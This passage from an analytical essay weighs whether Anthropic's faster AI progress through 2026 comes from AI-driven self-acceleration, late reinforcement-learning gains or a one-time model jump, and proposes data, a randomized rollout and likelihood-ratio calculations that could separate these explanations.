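McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. His statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, promised a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" on the pace of its progress and where the company stood against its policy. The report could settle whether Anthropic considers the threshold crossed, but outsiders would still need evidence of what caused the progress to decide whether to count 2026 as self-acceleration.

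### Three explanations for the faster progress

METR prefers self-acceleration as the explanation for the pace in October 2026, but not for the start of the speed-up in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. The argument is convincing for a single breakthrough but less so for hiring, because a company can keep adding researchers.

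A second explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. OpenAI benefited in 2024 with its first reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to that year's acceleration. If Anthropic got much of the same benefit a year or more later, its growth would look slow until October 2025 and fast afterwards. This would also help explain why the acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers, some of whom had already benefited.

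In an Alignment Forum comment, Popst similarly argues that companies across the industry may be scaling up methods that started from very low spending and will soon become expensive, which would make the faster progress temporary. He points out that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, which he thinks began with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-Codex. That is a good argument against AI as the cause of the 2024 acceleration, but a much weaker one for 2026, when researchers had better tools.

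METR's finding about training compute counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which Anthropic just increased its total training compute faster. It doesn't obviously rule out a version in which the total grew as before while Anthropic moved a larger share to reinforcement learning or learned to use it better. METR may have been able to check this because it saw training compute in many areas, but the public can't.

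The third explanation is a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, together with a smaller lasting increase in the pace. An unusually large or well-trained model could cause such a jump. As thezvi argues, the newer unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but three models from one company are a small sample and don't rule out both changes together.

### Data that would separate the explanations

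All three explanations can produce the same gain over the first year. The table shows an invented index that used to rise by 10 points a year, with all gains counted from October 2025.

| Explanation | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceleration holds the pace at 1.9 times | 19 | 28.5 | 38 |
| Late gains from reinforcement learning end after a year | 19 | 24 | 29 |
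| Jump of 5 points, with the pace at 1.4 times throughout | 19 | 26 | 33 |

If a model's score is uncertain by 3 points either way, one model's score in April 2027 would not be enough to distinguish the last row from the first. By October 2027 the gap would be 5 points, and scores from several models would probably be enough. Compounding self-acceleration would bring more than 38 points. Continued fast growth would rule out only a temporary surge, because more hiring or more research compute could also sustain it.

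Anthropic's internal records could separate the causes sooner. If AI assistance is responsible, the stages of model development where researchers use it most should have sped up most, after allowing for extra staff and chips. METR had data on AI use, headcount and which employees had contributed to progress, so this comparison may be possible, but the public assessment gives no figures for separate stages of training. To test the second explanation, an analyst would need Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning over time and the gain from each increase. Gains that start large and shrink as spending rises would suggest that the surge is about to end.

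Better still, Anthropic could give a new internal model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the others, and compare how much each half improves the training process. Teams share code and ideas, so those still waiting for the model would benefit from the other teams' work, and the measured effect would be too small. Researchers might also postpone work until they got the better model, much as developers held back tasks from METR's productivity trial. But they would accept a month's delay far more readily than working without AI.

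Comparing companies would also help show whether AI assistance causes the acceleration. If it does, other developers should speed up as they come to rely on AI, regardless of when they adopted reinforcement learning. This comparison requires similar records from each company, but Naam notes that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI on AI's performance in their own work.

### What one uncertain case adds to the weights

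An analyst can mark each quarter with a fraction instead of 0 or 1, since logistic regression can use fractions. Given METR's view of the causes, she might mark the last quarter of 2025 as 0.2 and the third quarter of 2026 as 0.6. But AI use, revenue, spending and staff numbers tend to rise together at a fast-growing AI company, and the regression would give weight to any series that rose during the year. One year of data from one company can't show which of these series would also rise in the next self-acceleration.

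Anthropic's case is more useful for finding indicators that would have failed. If the speed-up was real, a trigger based on faster growth in training compute would have missed it. The case also bears on the number of researchers, where it was unclear whether a rise or a fall would signal self-acceleration. If hiring contributed to the speed-up, as one researcher believed, an index that treated falling headcount as a sign of self-acceleration would have pointed the wrong way, at least at this early stage.

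An analyst learns only a little about the hit rate of an indicator that did rise. Beforehand, she might consider every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. One certain hit would raise this average to 67 percent. If she is only 60 percent sure that the case is real, the average rises to 60 percent.

The same reading could also be a false alarm. If the indicator was high in one of ten earlier years, its false-alarm rate before 2026 was 10 percent and its likelihood ratio was 5. If 2026 was a real case, the ratio rises to 6.7. If it was an ordinary year, the indicator has been high in two of eleven such years, and the ratio falls to 2.75. Averaging the two results with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent gives 5.1, close to the original ratio of 5.
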